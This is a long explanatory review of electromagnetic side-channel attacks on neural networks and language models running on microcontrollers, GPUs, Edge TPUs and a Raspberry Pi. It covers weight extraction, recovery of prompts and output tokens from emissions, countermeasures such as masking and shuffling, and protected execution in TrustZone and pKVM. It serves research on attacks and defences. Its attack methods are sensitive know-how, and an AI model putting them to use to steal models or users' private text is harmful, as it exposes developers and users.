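In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used this kind of analysis to recover neural-network weights from microcontrollers, the small processors in products such as wearables and cameras. An earlier version, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), describes the method in detail. The researchers opened the package of an 8-bit chip, held an electromagnetic probe over it, and gave the network known random inputs between −1 and 1.

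The chip handles the 32-bit floating-point weights one byte at a time, so the attack could target individual bytes. Batina and colleagues assumed that the weights lay between −5 and 5 and tested values in steps of 0.01. With 1,000 traces, they could identify the correct values. In one test the best match was 0.890625 instead of 0.89, an error that hardly matters in a neural network but would ruin an attack on a cryptographic key.

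Once the attackers have the weights of one layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer, and repeat the process. They also need to know the activation function applied between layers, which they can identify from its running time. The simplest function took about 6 microseconds and the slowest about 814. The largest network in the preprint had only three hidden layers, with 6, 5 and 5 neurons.

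The evidence is weaker for the 32-bit chip that Batina and colleagues tested, an Arm Cortex-M3. They report success with twice as many measurements and show the result for one weight, but *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) lists weight recovery on that type of chip as unsuccessful.

Fillo and colleagues got a clearer result on a similar chip, the Cortex-M4, recovering all 32 bits of one first-layer weight with a profiling attack. They recorded 50,000 traces with known random weights, then needed 171 traces of the target network for a 99% success rate, or 263 for 100%. They used the same board for both phases, whereas a real attacker would normally have to train on one device and attack another, which may leak slightly differently.

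### Graphics processors

A GPU is harder to attack because it performs many multiplications at once, and their timing can vary between runs. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues attacked the GPUs of two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, in *BarraCUDA* (2023; published at USENIX Security 2025). They removed the heat sinks and found usable signals beside capacitors near the chips. They assumed the attacker knows the model's architecture and has an identical board for practice.

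The attack targets the running sums inside each layer. If sⱼ is the sum after j multiplications, then

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ.

An attacker who knows the inputs and the previous sum can test candidates for wⱼ, calculate the new sum from the best one, and continue with the next weight.

On the Jetson Nano, Horvath and colleagues report using known random inputs to extract 9,564 parameters, each 16 bits, from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. Some parameters required up to 20 million traces. On the Orin Nano, they extracted 316 weights, each 8 bits, from the first layer, typically with about 300,000 traces and never more than 3 million. They also recovered weights from a dense layer, the type that makes up most of a transformer, but had to choose the inputs. The GPU multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers in one instruction and stores only the total, so they set three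 of every four inputs to zero to isolate one weight at a time.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that multiply matrices and do most of the computation in large models. The researchers targeted a two-layer image network on the Orin Nano and recovered all 288 of the 8-bit weights in its first layer. They again chose the inputs so that three of every four were zero.

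A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, and *BarraCUDA* had predicted the power use of only one thread. The warp-level model in *Kraken* adds up the changes in all 16 running sums that the warp updates with the same weight at the same time:

P = Σ HD( sᵢ, sᵢ′ ), for i = 1 to 16,

where HD is the Hamming distance between the old sum sᵢ and the new one sᵢ′. The prediction then covers much more of the activity that the probe picks up.

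It is unclear how many traces this saves. *Kraken* gives averages of both 300,000 and 100,000 traces and contrasts them with millions in the earlier work, but *BarraCUDA* had also reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights. The newer attack's target was harder, though, because the GPU ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz and did more work in parallel.

The researchers got a clearer improvement by combining readings from several moments in the same trace. A network uses each weight repeatedly with different inputs, so they added the readings from two or three of these moments, squared the total, and correlated it with the sum of the predictions. With three moments, they identified one weight after about 10,000 traces. A language model would offer many such moments during prefill, when it uses each weight for every token in the prompt.

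### A language model at a distance

*Kraken* also includes an exploratory test on Llama 3.2 1B, running with 16-bit weights on an RTX 4090, a large desktop GPU. The researchers placed an antenna 100 cm from the chip, behind glass, and recorded its emissions with a software-defined radio. They targeted the eighth weight in each of three attention matrices in the first layer, and assumed the attacker already knew the inputs and the first seven weights. This left 5,106 candidates for each target.

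Even with considerable help, the test ranked the correct candidate first for only one of the three weights after 2 million traces. For the other two, 4 and 11 wrong candidates still scored higher. Horvath and colleagues say that exploiting the leak at this distance isn't yet practical. The emissions also showed how many tokens the model generated. Other researchers have used emissions at close range to recover users' text.

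Without knowing the first seven weights, the attacker would face a far larger search, because the GPU stores only the sum of eight products. The attacker would have to guess the target weight together with the total of the other seven products. *Kraken* puts this at up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. The attacker would also have to keep that total constant while changing the eighth input. An attacker can set the inputs of an image network directly, but with a language model can choose only the tokens, not the individual numbers in their fixed embedding vectors.

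The experiments differ in what they recovered and how much help the attacker had.

| Experiment | Hardware | Weights recovered | Inputs | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CSI Neural Network* | 8-bit microcontroller | Individual 32-bit weights, to about 0.01 | Known | About 1,000 |
| *Guess My Weight* | Cortex-M4 | One 32-bit weight, exactly | Known | 171 for 99% success, after 50,000 for profiling |
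| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | 9,564 16-bit parameters in two layers | Known | Up to 20 million |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | 316 8-bit weights in the first layer | Known, or chosen for the dense layer | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken*, close range | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 8-bit weights in the first layer | Chosen, three of every four zero | 100,000 or 300,000 on average |
| *Kraken*, 100 cm | RTX 4090 | One of three targeted 16-bit weights | Known, along with seven neighbouring weights | 2 million |

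### Recovering the architecture from an Edge TPU

All the GPU attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. If the architecture is secret, emissions can reveal it too. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) recovered architectures this way on a Jetson Nano, but Kurian and colleagues note that the method works only for models the attacker already knows.

Kurian and colleagues developed a more general method for Google's Edge TPU, a neural-network accelerator, on a single-board computer called the Coral Dev Board. Google doesn't publish the chip's internal design. The researchers removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the surface to find where the signal was strongest, and deduced that the chip runs at 500 MHz.

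They then recovered the network's hyperparameters (settings such as the type and size of each layer) one layer at a time. For each layer, the attacker runs possible configurations on the device and compares their emissions with those of the secret model. NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* reports that the researchers compared 5,000 emission signatures per layer. A ten-layer network would therefore take 50,000 comparisons, whereas testing every combination of layers would take about 10³⁷.

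The method was 99.91% accurate on networks including MobileNet V3 and ResNet-50. The result contains no weights, so the attacker would still have to recover or train them, although the university describes it as effectively a copy of the model. The attacker must also be able to run other models on the same device. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, describes a related attack on the Edge TPU that recovers the inputs.

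Recovering the architecture could help someone studying a closed language model such as Apple's, but the experiments covered image networks on a Coral board, not language models on phones.

### How quantisation affects weight recovery

Weights stored in fewer bits leave fewer candidate values to test. *BarraCUDA* had to test about 35,000 for each 16-bit weight, even after limiting the range to between −5 and 5, compared with 256 for an 8-bit weight.

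In the deeper layers, 8-bit weights were harder to recover than 16-bit weights, even though each had far fewer possible values, because processors handle small numbers in batches. If one instruction combines four 8-bit weights and the attacker can't set any inputs to zero, there are 256⁴ possibilities, or about 4.3 billion. Horvath and colleagues therefore stopped after the first layer on the Orin Nano, while they could attack two layers with 16-bit weights on the older board.

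Four 4-bit weights have only 65,536 (16⁴) possible combinations, compared with 4.3 billion for four 8-bit weights. A program that unpacks 4-bit weights and multiplies them four at a time could therefore be easier to attack than an 8-bit model. An instruction that combined eight 4-bit weights would bring the total back to 4.3 billion. None of these experiments tested 4-bit weights, so the effect on a typical phone model is still unknown.

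An attacker could in principle find the 16-bit scale factors by applying the same analysis to the step where the program multiplies a group's total by its scale. Other numbers may have higher precision. The 8-bit network in *BarraCUDA* had 32-bit biases, which are constants added to each layer's sums, and the researchers didn't have enough computing power to recover them.

*Kraken* points out that quantisation also tells an attacker something about the weights before any measurement. The scale usually depends on the weight with the largest magnitude in the group, so that weight always gets the largest magnitude that can be stored. In the 4-bit scheme described earlier, every group must therefore contain a 7 or a −7.

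Knowing that each group contains a 7 or a −7 reveals little about any particular weight, because the attacker doesn't know which weight has that value. Only about 1% of all combinations of 32 integers from −7 to 7 contain neither value, so the rule excludes very few possibilities. It is more useful for catching errors, since a recovered group without a 7 or a −7 must contain a mistake.

### The effort for a billion weights

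After recording and aligning the traces, Horvath and colleagues took about five minutes to recover an 8-bit weight and six minutes to recover a 16-bit one. At five minutes each, a billion weights would take about 9,500 years on one machine, or almost a year on 10,000 machines. If the time fell in proportion to the number of traces, using 10,000 traces instead of 300,000, as in *Kraken*'s best case, would reduce the total to about 320 machine-years.

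Collecting the traces is easier because the attacker can use the same recordings for many weights. A phone that generates 20 tokens a second would produce 100,000 in under an hour and a half. But *BarraCUDA* needed at least 5 billion samples a second to detect the leak, or 250 million samples per token at that speed. At one byte per sample, 100,000 tokens would fill 25 terabytes, and the 3 million traces that some 8-bit weights needed would fill 750 terabytes.

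These estimates assume that the method works throughout a language model, which nobody has shown. The attacker must recover the layers in order, because the inputs to each layer depend on the weights before it. Even a 99% success rate per weight would leave 10 million errors in a billion weights, and errors in the early layers would spoil the predictions for later ones. Horvath and colleagues thought that fully extracting a network with only millions of parameters was beyond their own resources, but not beyond those of a government or large company.

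### Fine-tuned adapters

An attacker may need only a small part of the model. Many developers start from an open language model and adapt it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition. If W is an original matrix, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 weights and an adapter of rank 8, A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns. Together they contain 32,768 weights, compared with about 4.2 million in W.

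If a developer adapts one such matrix in each of 16 transformer blocks, the secret part has 524,288 weights. Recovering them at five minutes each would take about five years with one machine, or a month with 60. The attacker already knows the original weights, so calculating each layer's inputs requires recovering only the adapters before it. *Kraken* makes this argument for both close-range and distant attacks, but its experiments recovered no adapter weights.

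The advantage is greatest if the program keeps A and B separate. A developer can instead add BA to W before releasing the model, giving W′, so the device never processes the adapter separately. The difference between W′ and W still has rank 8, so in principle the attacker could recover all of it from 8 suitable rows and 8 suitable columns. Rounding W′ to 4 bits would mean the difference no longer had rank exactly 8, and could hide many of the small changes.

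### Masking, shuffling and shielding

Masking splits each secret number into random parts. In 8-bit arithmetic, which discards multiples of 256, a device can represent a weight of 10 as 3 + 7 in one run and as 200 + 66 in the next. It multiplies the input by each part separately and adds the results. Each part is random on its own, so the power used to process it doesn't correlate with the weight.

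*MaskedNet* (2019) applied this idea to a neural network in hardware, using masked versions of the additions, the activation function and the final choice of output. Splitting numbers into two parts protects against an attacker who looks at only one moment in the trace. An attacker can still combine readings from the moments when the device processes each part, much as *Kraken* combines several uses of one weight, but this normally takes more traces. Using more parts makes the attack harder, but *Double Strike* (2026) reports that the overhead of masking grows quadratically.

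Even basic masking can add large overheads. *BlackJack* (2023) cites latency overheads from 1.4 times for one specialised accelerator to 141 times for a masked general-purpose processor. Sources agree that one design that masks a whole network multiplies chip area by 5.9, but they disagree on its latency overhead. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) gives 3.5 times, whereas *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (2023) gives 3.5%. The latter also lists a design with an energy overhead of 5.5 times, which would be a serious drain on a battery.

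Masking would be particularly demanding for language models because they use almost every weight for each token. Giving a billion 4-bit weights a fresh random mask 20 times a second would require 10 gigabytes of random numbers per second. The processor would also have to handle two parts for every weight, and reading weights from memory already limits the speed of many language models on phones.

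Shuffling adds less overhead. The device performs the multiplications within a layer in a different random order each time, so the attacker doesn't know which one a reading belongs to. With N possible positions, the targeted multiplication occurs at any given moment in only one of N traces on average. This reduces the correlation by a factor of about N, which increases the number of traces the attacker needs by a factor of about N². Shuffling nine multiplications could raise that number from 100,000 to about 8 million.

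However, the shuffling can also leak information. Programs usually choose the order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, and *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites work showing that its division step reveals enough to put the traces back in order. *BlackJack* avoids this algorithm by shuffling in hardware, and reports that this adds 0.56% to the running time and 2.46% to the area of a small Arm chip. This requires a new chip, so it can't protect phones already in use.

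Some developers have tried to both save energy and hide the weights by approximating the calculations. MACPruning, the earliest such defence, randomly skips some multiplications. *Double Strike* describes an attack that breaks this type of protection. *BarraCUDA* suggests starting each running sum from the layer's bias instead of zero, which also adds little overhead. With 16-bit numbers, the attacker then has to guess the bias and the first weight together, from about 4.3 billion combinations. This wouldn't help Llama models, whose layers have no biases.

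According to *Kraken*, metal shielding works well against an antenna a metre away and adds no computation. It offers much less protection against the device's owner, who can open the case and remove the shield. A shield that covers only the chip might also fail to block signals from the surrounding power circuits, where Horvath and colleagues placed their probe. When they reported the Jetson leak, Nvidia recommended preventing physical access to the boards, which a company can't do once it has sold the device to the attacker.

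## Recovering prompts and output from electromagnetic emissions

Copying a model through its emissions means recovering hundreds of millions of weights, often from many thousands of recordings. An attacker who wants the user's words needs to recover much less, because they only have to tell each word's emissions apart from those of other words. Alhalawani and colleagues showed that a single recording can be enough. They attacked Llama 3.2 1B, running in llama.cpp on a Raspberry Pi 5, using a small magnetic probe under the circuit board, directly below the processor.

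### Why the output layer leaks

To choose each token, the program rounds the 2,048 numbers in the hidden state h to 8-bit integers, then multiplies them by each of the 128,256 rows of 6-bit weights in the output layer W. The processor therefore handles the same 2,048 integers in the same order 128,256 times per token. Any effect they have on the emissions recurs throughout the 22.5 milliseconds this step takes.

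The step is also easy to find because the embedding lookup, the 16 transformer blocks and the output layer appear as separate stretches of signal in a recording of one token.

To locate the leak more precisely, Alhalawani and colleagues hid parts of the recordings from an attack model they had already trained. Hiding a single piece below 150 MHz from the middle third of the output-layer step, when the processor does the multiplications, could reduce the attack model's accuracy to almost zero. Hiding parts of the beginning, when the processor loads the weights, or the end, when it converts the integer results back to floating-point numbers, had much less effect.

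The researchers think that integer arithmetic and a fixed memory layout make the leak more consistent. But they didn't test an unquantised model, so it is unclear whether quantisation makes the attack easier or harder. Even very coarse rounding doesn't remove this kind of leak from image networks. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, attacked a network with 2-bit weights and activations running on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can configure. Using the chip's emissions, they correctly identified 44% of the time which of ten kinds of image the network was processing, compared with 10% for guessing.

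### Recognising 50 known words

The first attack on the Raspberry Pi identifies words from a fixed list. Alhalawani and colleagues chose 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". Each prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by one of these words, so the word was always the second token of the answer. They made 120,750 recordings, or 2,415 per word, and set aside 18,113 of them for the final test.

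Each recording contains about 11.25 million readings, or one for every three processor cycles. The researchers first trained attack models directly on these readings, but the models predicted the right word only 5–7% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing. Even a model with more than a billion weights did no better.

They then turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and gave it to ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. The network identified 97.2% of the words in the test recordings, using one recording for each guess. Its earlier training on classifying photographs greatly improved its accuracy. In a pilot with 30 words, it scored 98.3%, while networks trained from scratch on spectrograms scored at most 22%.

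This attack doesn't require the model's weights. The attacker needs only a similar device and recordings of known words.

Its main weakness is that it always chooses one of the 50 words, even when the model has produced a different one. The researchers tested it on words outside the list to see whether low confidence would expose these mistakes. Confidence was lower for random English words and words that language models often use, but it stayed high for many medical words. A confident wrong answer could still reveal that the conversation is about health.

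False alarms would be a problem in ordinary conversation, where most tokens aren't on the list. If one token in 100 is on the list and 5% of the others also get a high-confidence match, the attacker would see about five false matches for every real one.

### Estimating the hidden state

The second attack can in principle recover any token. A different image network, EfficientNet-B0, looks at the spectrogram and produces an estimate ĥ of the hidden state. The attacker then calculates

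ẑ = Wĥ

and ranks all 128,256 tokens by their scores. LeftoverLocals used the same calculation on hidden states copied from graphics memory, whereas this attack has to estimate them from emissions. To train the network, the attacker needs the true h for each recording, which they can get by running the public model.

For the 50 profiled words, the correct token ranked first in 94.3% of the test recordings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the main set of recordings used one fixed prompt for each word, and the same prompt always gives the same hidden state. All 2,415 recordings of a word therefore had the same target, and the network had to learn only 50 vectors. Any estimate close enough to the correct word's vector would give the right token.

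The attacker needs more recordings to estimate hidden states than to choose from a list.

| Training recordings per word | Correct choice among 50 words | Correct token ranked first among 128,256 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1% | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% | 64.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| 2,000 | 97.2% | 94.3% |

At 500 recordings per word, profiling a vocabulary of 10,000 words would take 5 million recordings. A practical attack on free conversation would therefore need to recognise words it hadn't been trained on.

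### Words outside the training data

Alhalawani and colleagues tested this with 25 words they had left out of training. The first version of the attack placed the correct word among its top 100 guesses only 11.8% of the time. The correct word's median rank was 1,327, and the network tended to guess common tokens such as "I" and "the".

One cause is that different words have similar hidden states. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For example, if the hidden state for "clinic" is (10, 1) and the one for "nurse" is (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. A network that output (10, 0) for every recording would score 0.995 on both words, so training that rewards a high cosine similarity does little to make it distinguish them.

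Centring removes the shared part by subtracting the average hidden state μ from each target. The attacker trains the network to predict the remainder r = h − μ, then adds μ back before multiplying by W. In the example, μ is (10, 0) and the remainders are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In the researchers' data, centring reduced the average similarity between different words from 0.60 to about zero. The network's guesses for "clinic" then included "doctor" and "patient".

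The researchers also changed the training objective. The later versions multiply ĥ by W during training and reward a high rank for the correct token among all 128,256, instead of comparing ĥ with the true hidden state. The final version adds a penalty based on the highest-scoring wrong token.

| Version | Correct word in top 5 | Correct word in top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not reported | 11.8% | 1,327 |
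| With centring | 2.6% | 28.7% | 443 |
| Trained on the full vocabulary | 0.0% | 63.8% | 55 |
| With the extra penalty | 0.0% | 67.0% | 54 |

A random ranking would put the correct word at a median rank of about 64,000, so the final version narrows the possibilities considerably, but it doesn't identify the word. With centring alone, the correct word came first 0% of the time, and the final version didn't even place it in the top five. The 94.3% accuracy applies only to words used in training.

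The median rank may be just above 50 because the 50 profiled words fill most of the first 50 places whatever the recording contains. Training rewarded the network for ranking those words above everything else. An attacker who removed them from the list might find the correct word close to the top. However, related medical words might also rank highly for every recording, in which case the list would reveal the topic but not the word. The researchers could test this by checking where the 25 words rank in recordings of other words.

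An attacker could also use the surrounding text to choose among the top 100 candidates, as some of the cache attacks do with their incomplete data. Alhalawani and colleagues didn't try this, and their two-token answers would have given a language model little context.

### From the hidden state to the prompt

The third attack tries to recover the user's prompt from the hidden state, which reflects all the text so far. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, except in cases with probability zero, different prompts give different hidden states in models of this type. Its algorithm, SipIt, recovers the exact prompt one token at a time, starting with the first. At each position, it tries possible tokens until one produces the observed hidden state.

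Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, start with an approximate input and gradually adjust it until it produces the observed hidden states, converting it into tokens only at the end. Their tests on GPT-2, an older open model, led them to conclude that its last-layer states are as sensitive as the original text.

An attacker with a probe has much less information. The recordings give only an estimate of h, which may be too imprecise to distinguish prompts with similar but distinct hidden states. SipIt also needs the state at every position in the prompt, but a program normally runs the output layer only for the last one, so a recording of that step captures only what the final state retains about earlier positions.

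Alhalawani and colleagues therefore trained a model to guess the prompt from a single hidden state. A small network expands the estimated h into 48 vectors, which replace the word vectors at the input of T5-base, a language model that turns one text into another. T5-base then writes a likely prompt. The researchers trained this system on about 2.55 million pairs of prompts and hidden states, which they produced by running Llama in software. An attacker could generate such pairs the same way, without making more recordings.

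In 1,024 tests, the recovered prompts had an average semantic cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals, and 88.7% contained the exact keyword. One original prompt was "Say the words 'hello pregnancy' and nothing else, with no punctuation." The system reconstructed it from the recording as "Please echo back the phrase 'hello pregnancy' verbatim." In other cases, it shortened "influenza" to "influen" or replaced "sadness" with "sleep".

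The test was narrow, though, because every prompt gave the same instruction and only the keyword changed. The keyword was also the model's output, so the second attack could already recover it. An attacker who inserted the recovered word into a fixed sentence about repeating words might have scored just as well.

The training data contained none of the phrasings that the researchers used in their recordings. But it included 136,000 prompts made by filling in generic templates, some of which may have resembled the test prompts. The results therefore don't show whether the system could recover a question about someone's symptoms or finances.

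A longer answer might reveal more about the prompt, because each new token has its own hidden state. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir (2025) recovered hidden prompts from a model's token probabilities over several steps. When a system trained on 16 steps was given 32, its recovery rate rose by 5 to 27 percentage points. But Nazir used exact probabilities, while estimates from emissions might contain errors that don't cancel out.

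### Laboratory conditions

The attack was easier than it would be in practice, partly because Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor at 1,500 MHz, so the output layer took almost the same time in every recording. A processor normally changes speed with its workload and temperature, which stretches or compresses the signal. The researchers suggest handling this by using more specialised measuring equipment and profiling under a range of conditions.

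They also modified the program to send an electrical signal at the right moment, and used it to cut each recording to the output-layer step. They say an attacker wouldn't need this signal, because software could find the step by searching for its characteristic pattern. That is plausible, since the stages are easy to see. But they used the signal for both the training and test recordings, so the published accuracies don't include any errors that automatic alignment would add.

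The reference device and the victim's device would also differ in a real attack. The study describes experiments on one Raspberry Pi, with training and test recordings from the same collection. Even on one board, moving the probe can change the signal. The researchers acknowledge that differences between recording sessions are a problem and propose training on several sessions, but they don't report testing that approach or a second board.

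The fixed prompt may be the biggest simplification. A word's hidden state changes with the text before it, so the researchers compared states for the 50 words across 17 prompts. Average similarity was 0.82 for the same word in different prompts, 0.71 for different words in the same prompt, and 0.60 when both differed. Both the word and the prompt therefore affected the state, with the word having a somewhat larger effect. The researchers don't report how often an attack trained on one prompt recognises words in another.

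Also, the keyword appeared in both the prompt and the answer. The hidden state reflects both, so the first attack may have learned to distinguish 50 prompts rather than 50 output words. An experiment using prompts that lead to the keyword without containing it, such as a description of a disease, would show which it had learned.

### Earlier attacks on user input

Two of the same researchers had worked on an earlier attack, ScaAR, which tried to recover the category of a user's image instead of the image itself (Liu, van Hoek and colleagues, 2025, *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel*). With a medical scan, for example, the name of the disease may be all an attacker wants. On an FPGA, ScaAR identified the correct category out of ten in 46–93% of cases, depending on the network and the images. When the researchers dismantled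 and reassembled the measuring equipment, accuracy for one network fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%.

On a Raspberry Pi 3, ScaAR reached 96.3% accuracy, although the network under attack classified only 72.4% of such images correctly. The emissions might contain information that the network fails to use, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something else, such as gradual drift in the signal between categories, may have helped the attack.

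Liu, van Hoek and colleagues also ran a first test on a language model, Qwen2 0.5B, on a Raspberry Pi 5 running at 300 MHz. Longer answers produced longer recordings, so a recording's length reveals the number of tokens. The researchers compared recordings for two tokens, "H" from "Happiness" and "Sad" from "Sadness", and found a clear statistical difference. Alhalawani and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, they were the first to recover a local model's tokens from its emissions. This is consistent with the earlier test, in which Liu, van Hoek and colleagues distinguished two known tokens but didn't try to identify unknown ones.

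### What remains untested on phones

None of these experiments attacked a language model on a phone. Liu, van Hoek and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone hides an antenna near a locked phone while it labels the owner's photos, but they didn't test it. A phone's casing would keep the probe further from the processor than it was on the open board, and phones usually have metal shields over their chips to reduce radio interference. Other apps would add emissions.

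A phone may also run the model on its GPU or NPU. Alhalawani and colleagues expect GPUs to be harder to attack because they do more work in parallel and can run at higher clock speeds. Pankner and colleagues recovered inputs from Google's Edge TPU, so a dedicated neural-network chip doesn't necessarily prevent the leak. But an attacker would have to profile each type of chip separately, and possibly each version of the software.

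The FPGA experiments show that an attack model can be specific to one implementation. Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues built the same image network in four ways on one board and trained an attack on each. Accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing, or 15% at best, when they tested each attack on the other three versions. Phone software changes less drastically than an FPGA's circuits, but an update that reorganised the multiplications could still make the attacker's old training data useless.

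Closed weights would block the second and third attacks as Alhalawani and colleagues carried them out. To attack Gemini Nano or Apple's models, someone would need the output layer and a way to obtain hidden states for training. If the phone's software revealed logits, the attacker could recover WG, the output layer multiplied by an unknown matrix G, and train the network to estimate G⁻¹h instead of h. That would still be enough to rank the tokens. The first attack would not need this workaround, because it uses only recordings of known words.

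### Countermeasures

Alhalawani and colleagues propose shielding the device, randomising the order of the calculations, and masking the numbers in the output layer, but they didn't test any of these measures.

A program could process the rows of W in a random order for each token without changing the logits. But it would still use the numbers in h in the same order within each row, so it might need to randomise that order too.

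Masking is simpler for the output layer than for most of the model. The program can split h into two random parts, h₁ and h₂, and calculate

Wh = Wh₁ + Wh₂.

The program doesn't have to mask W to protect the user's text, and W is public in this case anyway. Doing the multiplication twice would add at most 22.5 milliseconds per token on the Raspberry Pi. But the program would still have to handle the finished logits, which depend on the text, as do the calculations in the 16 transformer blocks. If the program protected only the output layer, an attacker might measure one of these other steps instead.

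Doing less work in parallel can also weaken the attack on some hardware. In the FPGA experiments, spreading the network's calculations over more clock cycles reduced the attack's accuracy from 50% to 27%. It also made image processing 13 times slower, and few phone users would accept that slowdown in a chatbot.

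## Running the whole model inside protected hardware

Encrypting a model file doesn't protect the weights from an attacker who controls the operating system. Maar (2026) showed in *OEMpocalypse Now* that an ordinary app can gain that control on recent flagship phones from Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo. A stronger defence keeps the decrypted weights, and all the calculations that use them, in memory that the operating system can't read. Arm-based phones offer two ways to do this, TrustZone and protected virtual machines.

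### TrustZone

TrustZone gives each processor core two states, secure and non-secure. Android and its apps run in the non-secure state and are called the normal world. The secure world has its own small operating system and a few trusted apps, which handle sensitive jobs such as storing keys. To switch worlds, a program issues a special instruction that passes control to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the chip. The monitor saves the current world's state and resumes the other world.

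A hardware filter keeps the normal world out of secure memory. According to Wang and colleagues, it blocks cores in the non-secure state from accessing eight regions, each an unbroken range of physical addresses. A second filter stops the normal world from controlling secure devices. Some devices, including the NPU, can read memory without going through the processor, so the first filter also checks which devices may read each region.

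In *TZ-LLM*, the model file stays in ordinary storage, encrypted with a model key. The model key is encrypted with a second, hardware-protected key that only the secure operating system can use. That system releases the model key only to the trusted app that runs the model, so someone who copies the file cannot read it.

A flaw in the secure monitor, the secure operating system, the trusted app or the chip could expose the weights. TrustZone also doesn't encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect the weights from someone who can read the memory chips directly.

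### Protected virtual machines on Android

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system on shared hardware. The software that manages virtual machines, called a hypervisor, can normally read everything inside them. If the hypervisor is part of the main operating system, that system can read everything too. Android's protected KVM (pKVM) is designed to prevent this by putting a small trusted hypervisor beneath Android's kernel. The rest of the virtual-machine software stays in the kernel, where it has no special access.

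The protection relies on the two tables the processor uses to translate a program's address into a physical location. The operating system controls the first table, and pKVM controls the second. When Android gives a page of memory to a protected virtual machine, pKVM removes that page from Android's second table, so no address Android can use leads to it.

Moon, Kim and colleagues describe the rules for sharing pages in *ASGARD*, a 2025 paper that builds on pKVM. Each page has one owner, which can be Android, a virtual machine or the hypervisor. The owner can give the page away or lend it. Android still decides how much memory each virtual machine gets and can take pages back at any time, but pKVM wipes them first. pKVM also controls similar tables for devices, in units called IOMMUs, so a device under Android's control can't read a protected page either.

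On the Armv8 chips in many existing phones, pKVM's protection also depends on the phone manufacturer's TrustZone software, because that software runs in the secure world and can read all of the normal world's memory, including the hypervisor's.

| | TrustZone | pKVM |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the memory | A hardware filter | Address tables that the hypervisor controls |
| Shape of protected memory | Eight unbroken regions | Any collection of pages |
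| Operating system inside | Small and specialised | Ordinary Linux, if the developer wants it |
| Trusted software | Secure monitor and secure operating system | The hypervisor, plus the secure monitor and secure world |
| Protection from physical attacks on memory | No | No |

### Why a language model fits badly

Phone makers designed the secure world for small jobs, and it usually has 10 to 32 MB of memory, according to Moon and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B quantised to 8 bits needed at least 260 times as much: 8.4 GB, including its key-value cache and other working data. Phones have at most about 24 GB in total, so permanently reserving 8.4 GB for a model that is often idle would leave too little for other apps.

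Allocating the memory only when the model runs causes a different problem, because TrustZone needs contiguous regions. After a phone has been on for a while, its free memory is scattered in small pieces, so the kernel has to move other apps' data to make room.

Phone makers also usually assign the NPU and its driver to the normal world, because ordinary apps use the NPU for jobs such as recognising text in photos. On Wang and colleagues' test board, the Rockchip NPU driver and the parts of Linux it relies on have about 60,000 lines of code, compared with 17,000 for the entire secure operating system. Moving the driver into the secure world would greatly increase the amount of code that has to be free of serious flaws. Switching the NPU from one full driver to another would also take 32 milliseconds each time.

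Wang and colleagues used a 512-token prompt to measure the combined overhead in a simple design that loads the model into the secure world for each request and runs it on the main processor.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting the program and creating the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
| Obtaining 8 GB of unbroken memory | Up to 4.2 s |
| Decrypting the weights | 0.9 s |
| Remaining start-up work, mainly reading the file | About 4.2 s |
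| Processing the prompt | 164 s |

The first four steps add a total of 11.6 seconds. The fourth figure is that total minus the other three, and it is consistent with the read speed of the board's storage, about 2 GB a second. The user would wait almost three minutes for the first word.

Most of that delay comes from not using the NPU, which processes prompts for this model 12.5 times as fast as the main processor. With the NPU, the 164 seconds of prompt processing would drop to about 13. The 11.6 seconds of start-up work would then account for nearly half of the wait, so a practical design has to use the NPU and also shorten start-up.

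Earlier designs partly solved the problems of running a whole model inside protected hardware. According to Moon and colleagues, GPUReplay runs accelerator tasks in the secure world with a minimal driver, but only tasks recorded beforehand. StrongBox shares a GPU between the two worlds by changing the secure monitor, which adds code to the most privileged part of the phone. Wang and colleagues describe SecDeep, which permanently assigns accelerators to the secure world and so restricts what ordinary apps can do. Other designs leave some calculations outside the secure world and disguise the weights.

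### How TZ-LLM moves the boundary of secure memory

TZ-LLM enlarges the secure region when the model starts and shrinks it afterwards. It uses a Linux feature that reserves an unbroken range of memory but lets apps use it in the meantime, provided the kernel can move their data elsewhere. The system then loads the model piece by piece:

1. The kernel clears the next part of the range by moving apps' data out of it.
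2. The normal world reads a piece of the encrypted model file into the space.
3. The secure operating system extends the protected region over it, after checking that the new part directly follows the previous one.
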